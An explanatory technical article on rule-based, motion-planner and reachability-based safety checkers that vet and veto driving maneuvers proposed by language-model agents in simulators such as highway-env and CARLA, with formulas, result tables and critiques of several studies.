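# Rule-Based Safety Checkers over Language-Model Driving Agents

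## How a language model drives under a safety checker

A language-model driving agent is a car, nearly always a simulated one, that takes its maneuvers from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer it. Some agents instead use a vision-language model (VLM), which also accepts images. A maneuver is a coarse decision, such as changing to the left lane, slowing down or stopping. Ordinary control software, not the model, steers and brakes. Since 2023, several research groups have placed a program called the checker between the model and the controls. It tests each maneuver the model proposes and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Researchers call the car under study the ego vehicle.

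### One decision from start to finish

The cycle described in *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) is typical. It starts with the route, drivable lanes, detected obstacles and weather, which the car's other software already holds. A small program turns this data into English by filling in template sentences. The text goes to an LLM (OpenAI's GPT-4o in most tests), which returns a ranked list of proposals, each pairing a speed action with a lane action. The checker works down the list and stops at the first pair it can verify as safe. A controller then carries out that pair, or a trajectory planner works out an exact path for it. If nothing on the list passes, or the model fails to answer in time, the car follows a fallback, usually braking in its lane.

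One of their test cases shows the whole sequence. The ego vehicle was approaching a German intersection at 7.7 m/s (about 28 km/h), already braking, and the user's instruction was to drive faster. GPT-4o proposed, in order:

1. accelerate and move to the right lane;
2. keep speed and move to the right lane;
3. decelerate and stay in lane.

The checker vetoed the first two proposals because they led to a collision, and passed the third. The researchers then added three traffic rules to the check, and the third proposal failed too. The car was going too fast to restore the legal distance to the vehicle ahead without braking abruptly, which another of the rules forbids without a reason. With all three proposals vetoed, the car fell back to an emergency stop instead of the normal maneuver the first check had allowed. The veto rates below therefore depend on how strict the checker is as well as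 on what the model proposes.

### What the model receives and what it may answer

SanDRA's prompt has three parts. The first tells the model to reason step by step and then return a ranked list of the best few action pairs. It also contains any command from the user, the model's previous actions, and the actions currently permitted. The second part describes the ego vehicle's speed, orientation, steering angle, and acceleration, along with the road type, the weather, and the neighboring lanes and their direction of travel. The third gives each surrounding vehicle's lane, distance ahead or behind, speed, acceleration, and, where useful, time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed).

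The model can choose from four speed actions (keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop) and three lane actions (follow the lane, go left, go right), so there are at most twelve pairs. A program removes the impossible pairs before the model chooses. On a single-lane country road, for instance, the only lane action left is to follow the lane. The model must also answer in a fixed format so that software can read the reply.

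Other systems vary this design. In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), the agent names only a target lane. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a description of the scene and a short memory of its recent decisions, with the safety checker's results for them. The model picks one of seven templates, such as "speed up" or "lane changing left". Each template, apart from the occasional undefined one, expands into a few intensities, such as soft, normal and hard braking.

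*AutoAgent0* (2026) departs furthest from the pattern. A conventional neural network does the everyday driving, and the system calls a VLM for a recovery maneuver only after the checker has rejected every path the network proposed. The VLM receives images from the front camera and chooses from a library of fifteen maneuvers, including reversing and a three-point turn. The system's results should be read with the VLM's limited role in mind.

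Many of the experiments run in highway-env, an open-source highway simulator with an even smaller vocabulary. Its standard action set, as Farama Foundation's *Actions* documents it, has five entries. Lin and colleagues had to map their own pairs onto them:

| highway-env action | Matching pairs in SanDRA |
|---|---|
| LANE_LEFT | left lane, with keep, accelerate or decelerate |
| IDLE | follow lane, keep |
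| LANE_RIGHT | right lane, with keep, accelerate or decelerate |
| FASTER | follow lane, accelerate |
| SLOWER | follow lane, decelerate |

Each action changes only a target lane or a target speed, and built-in controllers then steer and accelerate toward the target. The mapping to these actions loses some detail. "Left lane, decelerate" and "left lane, accelerate" both become LANE_LEFT, so the car may not do exactly what the checker approved. The simulator also has no emergency stop, so Lin and colleagues used a harder-braking version of SLOWER as their fallback. When an action is unavailable, such as a lane change at the edge of the road, highway-env treats it as IDLE. An unusable answer can therefore be discarded without the checker intervening, and a count of vetoes would miss it.

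### Why use a language model, and why not alone

The main reason to use a language model for driving is to handle rare situations, such as a mattress on the motorway, that driving software trained on ordinary traffic has seldom seen. *VLM-CASE* (2026) makes the usual argument that models trained on web-scale text and images have broad world knowledge and can reason about scenes outside any driving data set. Passengers can also instruct the model in ordinary language. Lin and colleagues did this by inserting commands such as "drive faster" or "do not change lanes too often" into the prompt. Unlike a conventional neural network, the model can also give a reason for its choice in words, though a plausible reason does not prove that the choice is safe.

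One reason not to trust a language model to drive alone is that it can invent facts. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that driving models may brake for objects that do not exist or miss real pedestrians. It adds that a correct decision can still be unsafe if it arrives too late. Another reason is the model's weak grasp of physics. Sun and colleagues compare the LLM to a "brain in a vat" because it can produce a sensible-sounding command without any precise grasp of what the car can do or where the command will lead.

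Both weaknesses show up in actual runs. Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier LLM driver that has a memory and reviews its own decisions. In one dense highway scene, DiLu failed to account for how its braking would affect the distance to the car ahead and hit that car at the eighth step. *AutoAgent0* describes a blocked road on which Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, misread the motion of the blocking vehicle, the side on which to pass it, and the drivable area. The model switched from creeping forward to swerving left and back to creeping, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. Two much stronger models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed the same route without a collision. They too sometimes misjudge motion, but they corrected themselves when an attempt failed. Better models evidently help but do not guarantee safety, and *VLM-CASE*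 found no such guarantee built into the structure of the systems it reviewed, whether the model planned, set parameters, shaped rewards or drove directly.

### Where the checker comes from

The idea is older than LLM drivers and has two origins. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and some of the actions it tries are dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a "shield" around the learner, computed in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of the environment. The computation treats driving as a game against the environment. The shield permits only actions after which the car can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment does next. In the paper's example, a car is heading for a cliff, and the shield has to act while the cliff is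 still far off because braking at the edge is too late.

A shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces a chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Both placements require very little knowledge of the learner's inner workings, so the idea carries over easily to an LLM. SanDRA resembles both arrangements, since a filter limits the options in the prompt and a checker examines the answer. However, the filter is based only on what the road allows, and safety is left to the checker.

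The second root is online verification, which means checking a car's planned motion while it drives. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) checked whether the space the car might occupy could overlap with the space other road users might occupy, and demonstrated this on a real vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) turned this into a safety layer for existing motion planners, with a fallback for critical moments. Their standard, "legal safety", is that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Althoff also co-wrote SanDRA, which in effect replaces the motion planner with an LLM.

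Not all of the LLM systems have checkers as strong as the original shields. A shield as Alshiekh and colleagues define it looks ahead without limit, within its model of the world. Sun and colleagues simulate one second ahead. In its highway tests, SanDRA looks between 1.6 and 3 seconds ahead and relies on the fallback plan after that.

### The test worlds and what they leave out

highway-env is small and fast. By default, according to Farama Foundation's *Highway*, it simulates four lanes, 50 other vehicles and 40 seconds of driving. The agent receives a table of positions and speeds in place of camera images, so nothing can go wrong in seeing. The physics is simple as well: the standard vehicle follows a geometric model of steering that ignores friction.

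The other drivers are formulas. Farama Foundation's *Behavior* gives the one for acceleration, the Intelligent Driver Model:

v̇ = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d\*/d)²], with d\* = d₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, and d the gap to the car in front. The desired gap d\* is the sum of a fixed distance d₀ (10 m by default), a time margin T (1.5 s) multiplied by the speed, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δv. The constants a and b are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking, and δ, normally about 4, sets how sharply the car eases off near its desired speed. On an open road the last term of the formula vanishes and the car speeds up. As the gap shrinks, that term grows and the car brakes. A second formula allows a lane change only if the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake too hard. Drivers that follow these formulas are never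 distracted, never drift and never cut in maliciously, so a checker's assumption of reasonable traffic holds in highway-env by design.

CARLA is a three-dimensional city simulator with pedestrians, traffic lights and simulated sensors. Experiments in CARLA leave out different parts of real driving, depending on the set-up. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 trips among 30 vehicles and 8 pedestrians, but read the exact positions of everything from the simulator, which again removes errors of perception. *AutoAgent0* uses cameras and lidar on a CARLA benchmark of unusual events, such as animals crossing or a wall painted to look like a road, but the simulation pauses while the VLM computes a recovery, typically for about four seconds. According to the paper, its safety gains therefore do not show whether the system would protect the car during a real delay of that length.

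SanDRA trained models on real human driving from highD, a set of recorded highway trajectories, and tested on 800 scenes from MONA, an urban counterpart. It removed one vehicle from each scene and asked the model what that vehicle should do. In this open-loop test, the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the model decides, so its mistakes have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, such as a run in highway-env, each decision changes what happens next. In both sets of recordings, the human driver stayed in lane in more than 98% of the scenes and never came to a stop, which makes them a poor test of the rare situations that are supposed to justify using a language model.

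### Three events that go by the name of intervention

Papers in this field report how often the safety system stepped in, and the phrase covers three different things.

When the checker vetoes the model's first proposal, the system tries the next one on the list or asks the model again, and the car may well keep driving without interruption. Safe@1 tracks these vetoes by measuring the share of scenes in which the model's top choice passed.

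When the checker vetoes every proposal, the fallback takes over and usually brakes the car. Lin and colleagues report a fail-safe rate, the share of time steps on which the fallback ran. Readers can't infer the quality of the model's first choices from this rate. In the highway tests, the simulator also often started the ego vehicle too close to the car in front, so the vehicle spent the opening seconds on emergency braking that no proposal could have avoided.

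**An emergency rule can override the car regardless of what the model proposed.** In the system of Sun and colleagues, a hard rule brakes for an imminent frontal collision before anything has evaluated the proposal, so it fires even if the model's output was "stop". *AutoAgent0* has guards that monitor a maneuver after the checker has approved it and interrupt it if a hazard appears or the car gets stuck. In that case, the approval may have been correct at the time, but conditions changed afterward.

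*AutoAgent0*'s figure for recovery events per kilometer is also easy to misread. It counts how often the checker rejected everything the conventional network proposed, before the VLM had produced any output.

The checkers fall into three families. The simplest apply a short list of rules, such as a minimum gap, or use a motion planner to search for a safe path for the maneuver. A second family, which includes SanDRA, computes every state the car could reach and checks those states against formal traffic rules. The third, used by Sun and colleagues, briefly simulates each option and scores the outcome.

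## Simple rule lists and motion planners as checkers

### A distance check the model may consult

One of the first LLM drivers to run in closed loop had a safety check that could not block its actions. In *Drive Like a Human*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to the highway-env simulator and gave it several small programs, called tools, to run before it answered. One tool lists the available actions, another identifies the cars a lane change would affect, and a third kind tests one action against one car and returns a line of text saying, for example, that the action is safe or may cause a collision. The model alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it chooses an action.

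In one example, the ego vehicle was following a car in the rightmost lane, with a faster car in the lane to its left. The tools reported that accelerating might cause a collision with the car ahead, that keeping speed was safe, and that moving left was safe with respect to the car there. GPT-3.5 moved left, on the grounds that the other lane gave it more flexibility. GPT-3.5 passed more than 60% of its runs without any training for the task.

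The paper does not give the distance rule behind these replies. Wang, Jiao and colleagues, who later used the code as a baseline under the name DriveLikeAHuman, call the rule a naive heuristic that ignores vehicle dynamics. It therefore classifies a gap as safe or unsafe without calculating whether the car could brake or steer in time. The tool also checks only one car at a time, and its result is only advice. Fu and colleagues describe no program that blocks the final answer, so a model that skips the test or misreads its result can still act.

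Writing the rules only into the prompt is an even weaker arrangement. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) prompted models to treat any time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous, to speed up only when it exceeded 3 seconds, and to change lanes only for a clear benefit. The models avoided collisions about as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning, and often better, but they did so by driving slowly and almost never changing lanes. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, idled or slowed down even with clear room to accelerate. A pass rate like the 60% above therefore means little without the car's speed.

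### Striking actions off the menu

Rules constrain a model more strongly when they act before it chooses. In *Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), hand-written driving rules remove infeasible and prohibited actions, and GPT-3.5 picks from what remains. This is the first of the two shield placements described earlier. Because the model cannot propose a forbidden action, there are no vetoes to count. The paper reports success rates but not the number of actions removed.

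The model also receives a risk estimate for each remaining action. To compute it, the program divides the surroundings into four areas (left lane, right lane, front and rear) and finds the shortest time to collision in each, counting it as infinite unless the car behind is the faster one. The program turns the result into a danger level: 4 for less than one second, 3 for one to two seconds, 2 for two to three, 1 for three to four, and 0 for anything longer. An empty area gets −1. The risk of the whole scene is a weighted average of the four levels:

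risk = 0.2 · L_left + 0.3 · L_rear + 0.3 · L_front + 0.2 · L_right

The risk of an action is the average risk of the scenes that followed it in the past, weighted by how often each one followed. Those scenes come from a graph that the researchers built by running a random driver in highway-env for about 100,000 frames per traffic setting.

The formulas have several blind spots. Two cars traveling at the same speed have an infinite time to collision however close they are, so tailgating at one meter gets level 0. The average can also understate a single acute danger. If the only other car on the road is one ahead that the ego vehicle will hit in under a second, the risk is 0.3 · 4 − 0.7 = 0.5. Four cars, each a comfortable three to four seconds away, give a risk of 1.0, twice as high.

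The graph lookup has a similar weakness. It normalizes the four levels, then compares scenes by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the normalization makes the levels add up to one, as the divergence ordinarily requires, an empty road and a road with an imminent collision on every side become identical.

The researchers tested each part of the system separately, in 40 runs of 30 decisions for each traffic setting. A run succeeded if it ended without a collision.

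| Success rate | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 7.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| with the risk graph | 17.5% | 22.5% | 15% |
| with the driving rules | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| with both | 80% | 72.5% | 45% |

In the lightest traffic, the rules raised the number of successful runs from 3 to 20 out of 40. In the densest traffic they raised it from 3 to 6, no more than the graph did. Wang, Wu and colleagues credit the strong result of combining the two to the graph's guidance in situations the rules do not cover. The full system still crashed in 22 of 40 runs in the densest traffic. The rules remove only plainly unreasonable actions from the menu, so the remaining ones can be unsafe, and the design does not check the action the model then picks.

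### Risk scores in the prompt

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDrive*, compute a more detailed risk score, which they adapt from a model of how human drivers perceive danger. The program lays a grid over the road and gives each cell a value for how strongly the driver expects the car to end up there. The values are highest close to the car, along the path it would follow if the steering angle stayed fixed. They fall with distance, while the field spreads sideways. Each nearby vehicle also has a cost, which is higher for trucks than for cars. The score multiplies the two and adds up the cells:

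risk = Σ over grid cells (cost × expectation)

The earlier model covered only the half-circle in front of the car. Zhou and colleagues extended it to the road behind by computing the same field for each following vehicle, with the ego vehicle as the object that might be hit. The fallback formula in the next system leaves out this danger from behind.

The raw risk scores mean little on their own. One highway scene scored 46,979.58, of which a single vehicle contributed 15,704.77. Zhou and colleagues therefore took 500,000 samples from recorded traffic and labeled the lowest 30% low risk, the highest 30% high risk and the rest medium. GPT-4 receives these labels as text and then picks an action.

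Percentile labels rank a vehicle against the others in the recordings, so 30% of the samples are labeled "high risk" whether the traffic was calm or dangerous. The researchers checked the labels against a common safety standard, a two-second following distance, and found that most low-risk samples met it. The score leaves out road edges and fixed obstacles, which the paper lists as future work. If GPT-4 chooses to move toward a vehicle labeled high risk, no program blocks the decision.

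On recorded traffic from highways, urban intersections and roundabouts, GPT-4 alone made safe choices 77.46%, 77.27% and 69.23% of the time, respectively. Adding the risk labels raised the rates to 100%, 95.46% and 100%. A memory of past cases raised the intersection rate to 100% as well.

These figures come from an open-loop test with a loose definition of safety. An action counted as safe if it would not disrupt other vehicles, for instance by making one brake suddenly. Recorded vehicles cannot react, so a person or program had to judge how they would have responded. The test was probably small, since every roundabout percentage is consistent with a total of 26 decisions. On highways, the model's agreement with the human driver's choice fell from 70.42% to 61.41% when it had the risk labels but no memory, which may be a sign of excess caution.

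In *Commit2Drive* (2026), two rule-based functions, when triggered, issue a decision in place of the model's, and a separate network turns it into a path. In one test run, the decision came from these functions in 7,375 of 26,209 steps (28.1%), and the path matched it in all but three of those steps. As with the emergency rules described earlier, this percentage is not a veto rate.

### A motion planner as the checker

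Wang, Jiao and colleagues used a motion planner as their checker. Unlike the earlier checks, a motion planner has to work out whether the car can physically carry out the maneuver. Theirs uses model predictive control (MPC), which solves for the best short sequence of controls under a set of constraints, carries out only the start of it, and then repeats the process from the new position.

The setting is a one-way, three-lane road in highway-env. GPT-4 receives a text description of the surrounding cars, including their positions, whether they are faster or slower than the ego vehicle, the time to collision, and their apparent intentions. It chooses a target lane for the next five control steps and gives its reasons. A prediction module gives the planner an interval, from x_min to x_max, for each surrounding car's future position. The researchers assume the true position always lies inside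 this interval.

The planner then looks for the acceleration and steering commands u that solve this problem over the next k steps:

minimize −x(t+k) + Σ ‖u(i+1) − u(i)‖

subject to

- s(i+1) = f(s(i), u(i)): the car's state s (position and speed) changes as a standard vehicle model f predicts;
- y_inf ≤ y(i) ≤ y_sup: the car stays between the edges of the road;
- Lane(y(i)) = the lane GPT-4 chose;
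- |x(i) − x_min(i)| ≥ L and |x(i) − x_max(i)| ≥ L, for every car predicted to be in that lane.

In the formulas, x is the position along the road, y is the position across it, and L is the required spacing. The first term of the objective rewards getting as far as possible, and the second penalizes abrupt changes in the controls. The objective does not reward extra distance from other cars, so only the constraints enforce safety.

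**Fixing the lane makes the problem much easier to solve.** Without GPT-4's choice, the planner would have to pick a lane number (0, 1 or 2) at each step as well as continuous steering and acceleration values. The lane number also determines which cars the spacing constraint applies to, so each sequence of lanes is in effect a separate problem, and ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. A problem that mixes whole-number and continuous choices in this way is called a mixed-integer nonlinear program, and it is hard to solve quickly. Once GPT-4 has chosen the lane, the list of relevant cars is known in advance, and the remaining problem is still nonlinear but has only continuous variables.

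The same calculation also checks the proposed lane. If the planner finds a solution, safe controls exist under the model's assumptions, and GPT-4 receives a message that the lane has passed. If the planner finds none, it vetoes the lane and GPT-4 must name another. Unlike a distance rule, this test rejects a lane that looks free but that the car cannot reach given its steering and braking limits.

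A veto does not always mean danger, because a solver working on a nonlinear problem can fail to find a solution that exists. Wang, Jiao and colleagues note that the harder problem, without a fixed lane, was often infeasible in practice. Yet any plan that stays in one lane and satisfies the easier problem also satisfies the harder one, so in at least some of those cases the solver may have missed a solution.

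### Two gaps in the printed constraint

The spacing constraint is meant to keep the ego vehicle away from every place where another car might be, but as printed, it only keeps the ego vehicle away from the two ends of the predicted interval. For example, if the prediction module places a car somewhere between 50 and 70 m and L = 5 m, an ego vehicle at 60 m passes both tests because it is 10 m from either end, although the other car may also be at 60 m. A correct constraint would require the ego vehicle to be below 45 m or above 75 m. The printed one also admits everything from 55 to 65 m.

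The hole exists whenever the interval is longer than 2L. A car approaching from behind in the same lane would usually enter the forbidden zone around the near end first. But a car changing lanes can enter the middle of the interval directly from the side, and this checker is meant to judge lane changes. The paper gives no value for L or for the width of its intervals, so the hole may never have existed in the experiments. The code may also differ from the formula.

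The second gap is that the constraint covers only cars in the lane GPT-4 chose. Halfway through a lane change, the ego vehicle still occupies part of its old lane, but the constraints as printed don't keep it away from the car ahead in that lane. Taken literally, the lane constraint would rule out this halfway position, since it would require the car to be in the new lane from the first step. The paper does not explain how the planner handles the transition.

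### Braking when no lane passes

If GPT-4's new choice fails too, or every lane does, the car switches to the fallback. It stays in its lane and accelerates at

a = −(v_e² − v_s²) / (2 · (x_l − x_e − ε))

where v_e is the ego vehicle's speed, v_s the speed of the car ahead, x_e the ego vehicle's position, x_l the nearest position at which the car ahead might be, and ε a safety margin. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, the leader at 25 m/s and a usable gap of 25 m, the formula gives (900 − 625) / 50 = 5.5 m/s² of braking. That is hard braking, though within a normal car's ability.

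The formula gives the braking needed to match the leader's speed within the present gap, here 5.5 m/s². If the leader keeps driving at 25 m/s, braking at 0.5 m/s² would be enough, because the leader moves forward while the ego vehicle slows. If the leader makes an emergency stop, 5.5 m/s² is too little. A leader braking at 8 m/s² stops in 39 m, so the ego vehicle has 64 m in which to stop and must brake at about 7 m/s². The controller can correct the figure as the leader slows, but the correction comes late.

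The formula also has no upper limit. With a usable gap of 5 m, it gives a deceleration of 27.5 m/s², roughly three times what a road car can achieve. If the leader is faster, the sign flips and the fallback makes the following car accelerate.

It also ignores the car behind. Wang, Jiao and colleagues call this choice optimistic and explain that the ego vehicle normally drives faster than the traffic around it, so a car behind is seldom closing in. They suggest that a more conservative version could take that car into account. The omission matters little in highway-env, where drivers are never distracted.

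### The first experiment

Wang, Jiao and colleagues ran their system for five episodes of 300 control steps each, in which GPT-4 made more than 300 decisions in total. The car never collided. They also ran DriveLikeAHuman five times as a baseline, after adding the same uncertainty about other cars' positions and adjusting its distance rule to match. It completed none of the episodes. Four ended in collisions at around the 30th to 50th step, and the fifth ended in an error in calling the language model.

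The car averaged 34.3 m/s, against 31.9 m/s for the baseline, with a maximum of 40 m/s, so it did not achieve this safety by driving slowly. It also needed far less time per decision, though still too much for a real road.

The baseline collided in all four of its valid trials and the system with the checker in none of its five, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But five episodes are weak evidence of how safe the system is, since a system that crashed in 45% of its episodes would still have about a 5% chance of getting through five without a collision. The comparison also cannot isolate the checker's contribution, because the baseline differed in its prompting, in how often it called the model, and in its low-level controller, which had no model of the car's dynamics. A run of GPT-4 with the same planner but no second chance after a veto would have been more informative, but the first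 study did not include one.

### Changing lanes in three states

The first system treats each decision separately, whereas a human driver merging into a busy lane edges over and waits to see whether the car behind makes room. The second study by Wang, Jiao and colleagues imitates this by splitting the lane change into three states. In "stay", the car remains in its lane. In "attempt", it moves midway between the two lanes and watches how the following car in the target lane reacts. In "finish", it completes the change. The planner still checks and executes the movement.

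GPT-4 decides when to go from one state to the next, and makes three checks before it does:

- **State:** the move must be one that the predefined scheme allows.
- **Safety:** the time to collision must be above a set threshold.
- **Prediction:** GPT-4 classifies nearby drivers as cooperative or aggressive from their times to collision over the past three steps, with a few human-labeled examples as a guide. If a driver seems too aggressive, the car does not proceed.

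A separate module monitors the first two checks and corrects GPT-4 when it breaks them, but leaves the third entirely to the model. This division is sensible because a program can verify a threshold but has no simple formula for another driver's character. However, if GPT-4 misjudges a driver, the module won't catch the mistake, and only the planner still can.

In the paper's example, the ego vehicle initially has too little space to move left, so it stays in its lane and accelerates past the slower car beside it. It then moves to the "attempt" position, estimates that the following driver is cooperative, and finishes the lane change.

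The planner from the first study is poorly suited to the straddling position because its lane function returns only left, middle or right. It would assign a car halfway between two lanes to one of them and apply the spacing constraint only there, but the car needs to keep clear of traffic in both. The paper gives no revised constraints for this case.

Over 17 episodes, the system completed every lane change without a collision. DriveLikeAHuman collided in eight episodes (47.1%), succeeded in seven (41.2%) and abandoned the other two. When the researchers removed the fallback from their own system, it collided in 23.1% of episodes, so the planner's veto was not enough without a safe action to follow it.

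### A barrier with some give

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also combines a language model with MPC, but handles an unsolvable optimization problem differently. The language model, SmolLM2-135M, is tiny by current standards. It takes a text description of the traffic as input, and a small added network turns its internal state into probabilities for three actions (change left, keep lane, change right) instead of an answer in words. The researchers trained the model's last layer by reinforcement learning for 40,000 steps in highway-env, with rewards for speed, overtaking and useful lane changes and penalties for collisions and close approaches.

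The safety layer is a planner with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The planner must choose controls that satisfy

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(this step), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

so the safety margin may shrink by at most a share γ at each step. A car that starts with a positive margin can approach the edge but never cross it. The ordinary spacing rule is the special case γ = 1, which allows the car to use up the whole margin in a single step. A smaller γ forces it to slow down earlier.

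LA-RL has two such functions. For the car ahead, the function is the gap minus both a fixed distance and an amount proportional to speed. For neighboring lanes, it is the sideways distance minus a fixed minimum, and it applies only when another car is nearly alongside. Both functions use γ = 0.8, and the planner looks 2 seconds ahead in ten steps of 0.2 seconds.

At γ = 0.8, the barrier is not much gentler than a plain distance limit. If the ego vehicle is closing on its leader at a steady 5 m/s, or 1 m per step, the barrier starts to restrict it only when the remaining margin falls below 1.25 m. With γ = 0.1, the restriction would start at 10 m.

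Shu and colleagues then soften the condition with a slack variable, an extra number that lets the solver relax the constraint in exchange for a penalty in the objective. The planner can then return a plan even when traffic makes the barrier constraint impossible to satisfy, whereas a planner with a strict constraint would fail. However, the rule that the car never crosses the edge of safety is guaranteed only while the slack is zero, although the paper's full title includes "Safety Guarantees". The system of Wang, Jiao and colleagues treats an unsolvable problem as a veto, whereas LA-RL penalizes the violation and the car continues with the model's choice.

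The main test used 100 runs of 60 seconds at each of three traffic densities on a three-lane road. A run failed if the car crashed or the planner could not find a solution.

| Success rate | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| PPO with attention | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| DQN | 67% | 24% | 7% |
| SO-DM | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM | 29% | 10% | 2% |

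PPO and DQN are standard reinforcement-learning methods. SO-DM and DRB-FSM are planning systems without slack, which Shu and colleagues consider the main reason they fail. In dense traffic they often brake too late, or their solver finds no solution and the run ends. PPO's 94% comes from a car that almost never changed lanes, the same passive driving that *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* found in language models. LA-RL averaged nearly four lane changes per run at low density and drove faster.

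Shu and colleagues also tested LA-RL in the three settings used for Hybrid-Driving. LA-RL succeeded in 97.5%, 92.5% and 80% of runs, compared with 80%, 72.5% and 45% for Hybrid-Driving. The two systems are hard to compare because LA-RL was trained in highway-env and has a planner that controls the car's exact movements, while Hybrid-Driving used an off-the-shelf GPT-3.5 and did not check its decisions.

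When the researchers lowered the penalty for using slack to violate the barrier, success in the same three settings fell to 90%, 87.5% and 77.5%. They conclude that the slack mechanism is crucial for safety, but the result more directly supports keeping the penalty high. Even that support is weak, because if they ran 40 episodes per setting, as the percentages suggest, success fell by only three, two and one episodes. They did not test a version without the barrier, or one with an ordinary network in place of the language model. The 84% success rate in dense traffic could therefore be due as much to the planner and the training as to any driving knowledge in SmolLM2.

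## Reachable sets and formal traffic rules as checkers

When a motion planner finds no path, it is unclear whether no path exists or the solver missed one. SanDRA avoids most of this ambiguity. It first turns each of the model's three ranked proposals into a formula, because the checker needs an exact definition of terms such as "decelerate" or "left lane". For each proposal, the checker then computes a region that contains every state the car could reach while carrying the proposal out, and removes the states in which the car would overlap another vehicle or break a traffic rule. If no states remain at some time within the horizon, the maneuver is impossible under the assumed conditions and the checker rejects it.

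### From a maneuver to a formula

Lin and colleagues write the formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The operator G ("always") means that the statement after it holds at every step up to the horizon. F ("eventually") means that the statement holds at some step, so FG means that from some step onward, the statement holds until the horizon.

| Action | Formula |
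|---|---|
| keep | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) |
| accelerate | G(a > 0.2) |
| decelerate | G(a < −0.2) |
| STOP | FG(in_standstill(x)) |
| follow lane | G(in_lane(x, L_cur)) |
| LEFT-LANE | FG(in_lane(x, L_adj_l)) |

x is the car's state, a is its acceleration in m/s², L_cur is its current lane and L_adj_l is the lane to its left. The car is at a standstill if its speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero. The formula for the right lane mirrors the one for the left. A proposal combines a speed formula and a lane formula, so "accelerate and follow the lane" becomes G(a > 0.2) ∧ G(in_lane(x, L_cur)), where ∧ means "and".

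Under these definitions, a car that speeds up for a second and then eases off has not "accelerated", because the condition must hold at every step. "Keep" leaves the car almost no freedom, while "decelerate" covers everything from lifting off the pedal to full braking. A proposal passes if any one way of carrying it out is safe, so a proposal to "decelerate" passes much more easily than one to "keep".

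Over a limited number of steps, "eventually always" is true exactly when the statement holds at the last step. STOP therefore means that the car is standing still when the horizon ends, and LEFT-LANE means that it is in the left lane then. SanDRA assumes a braking limit of 6 m/s², so with a horizon of 2.5 seconds, a car can stop by then only from 15 m/s or less. At 20 m/s, the checker would reject STOP even on an empty road.

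The same deadline applies to lane changes. With sideways acceleration limited to 4 m/s², a car that starts out driving straight can move only 0.32 m sideways in 0.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues tested horizons of 0.4, 1 and 2 seconds on recorded city traffic and found that the shorter ones often ended before a lane change could finish. The checker therefore vetoes some maneuvers for taking longer than the horizon, even though they may be safe.

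The lane condition, by contrast, is loose. As printed, it is true if any part of the car overlaps the lane, so a car straddling the line counts as being in both lanes. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane would satisfy LEFT-LANE after shifting 0.85 m to the left. The collision check handles straddling correctly because it compares the car's whole outline with every other vehicle, whatever its lane, whereas the spacing constraint of Wang, Jiao and colleagues covered only the chosen lane.

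### Adding the traffic rules

To each proposal's formula, SanDRA can add three German traffic rules, on following distance, abrupt braking and speed. German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The checker computes that distance as

d_safe = v² / (2·|a_min|) − v_obs² / (2·|a_obs,min|) + v · t_d

where v and v_obs are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leader, a_min and a_obs,min their hardest braking, and t_d the ego vehicle's reaction time. The formula adds the ego vehicle's braking distance to the distance it covers before reacting, and subtracts the leader's braking distance.

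Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s behind a lead car doing 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking limits of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10 m/s² for the lead car. The required gap is 625/12 − 400/20 + 25 · 0.4 = 52.1 − 20 + 10, or about 42 m. The experiments used a limit of 12 m/s² for the lead car, which raises the gap to 45 m. If the lead car could brake no harder than the ego vehicle, 29 m would be enough, so about a third of the required distance can depend on the braking limit assumed for the lead car.

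The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough when the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower, which SanDRA assumes. When the follower can brake harder, the gap can be smallest while both cars are still moving, so they can touch even if their stopping points are far enough apart. Pek and Althoff give a second formula for that case in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

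As a temporal formula, the distance rule is

G(precedes(x_obs, x) → keeps_safe_distance(x, x_obs))

which means that at every step, if the other vehicle is ahead, the gap must exceed d_safe. "Every step" includes the present one. A car that is already too close therefore fails the rule with every proposal, including a proposal to brake and restore the gap. Only the fallback can restore it, which is why the highway runs so often began with emergency braking. Lin and colleagues simplified the printed formula by leaving out the treatment of cars that cut in.

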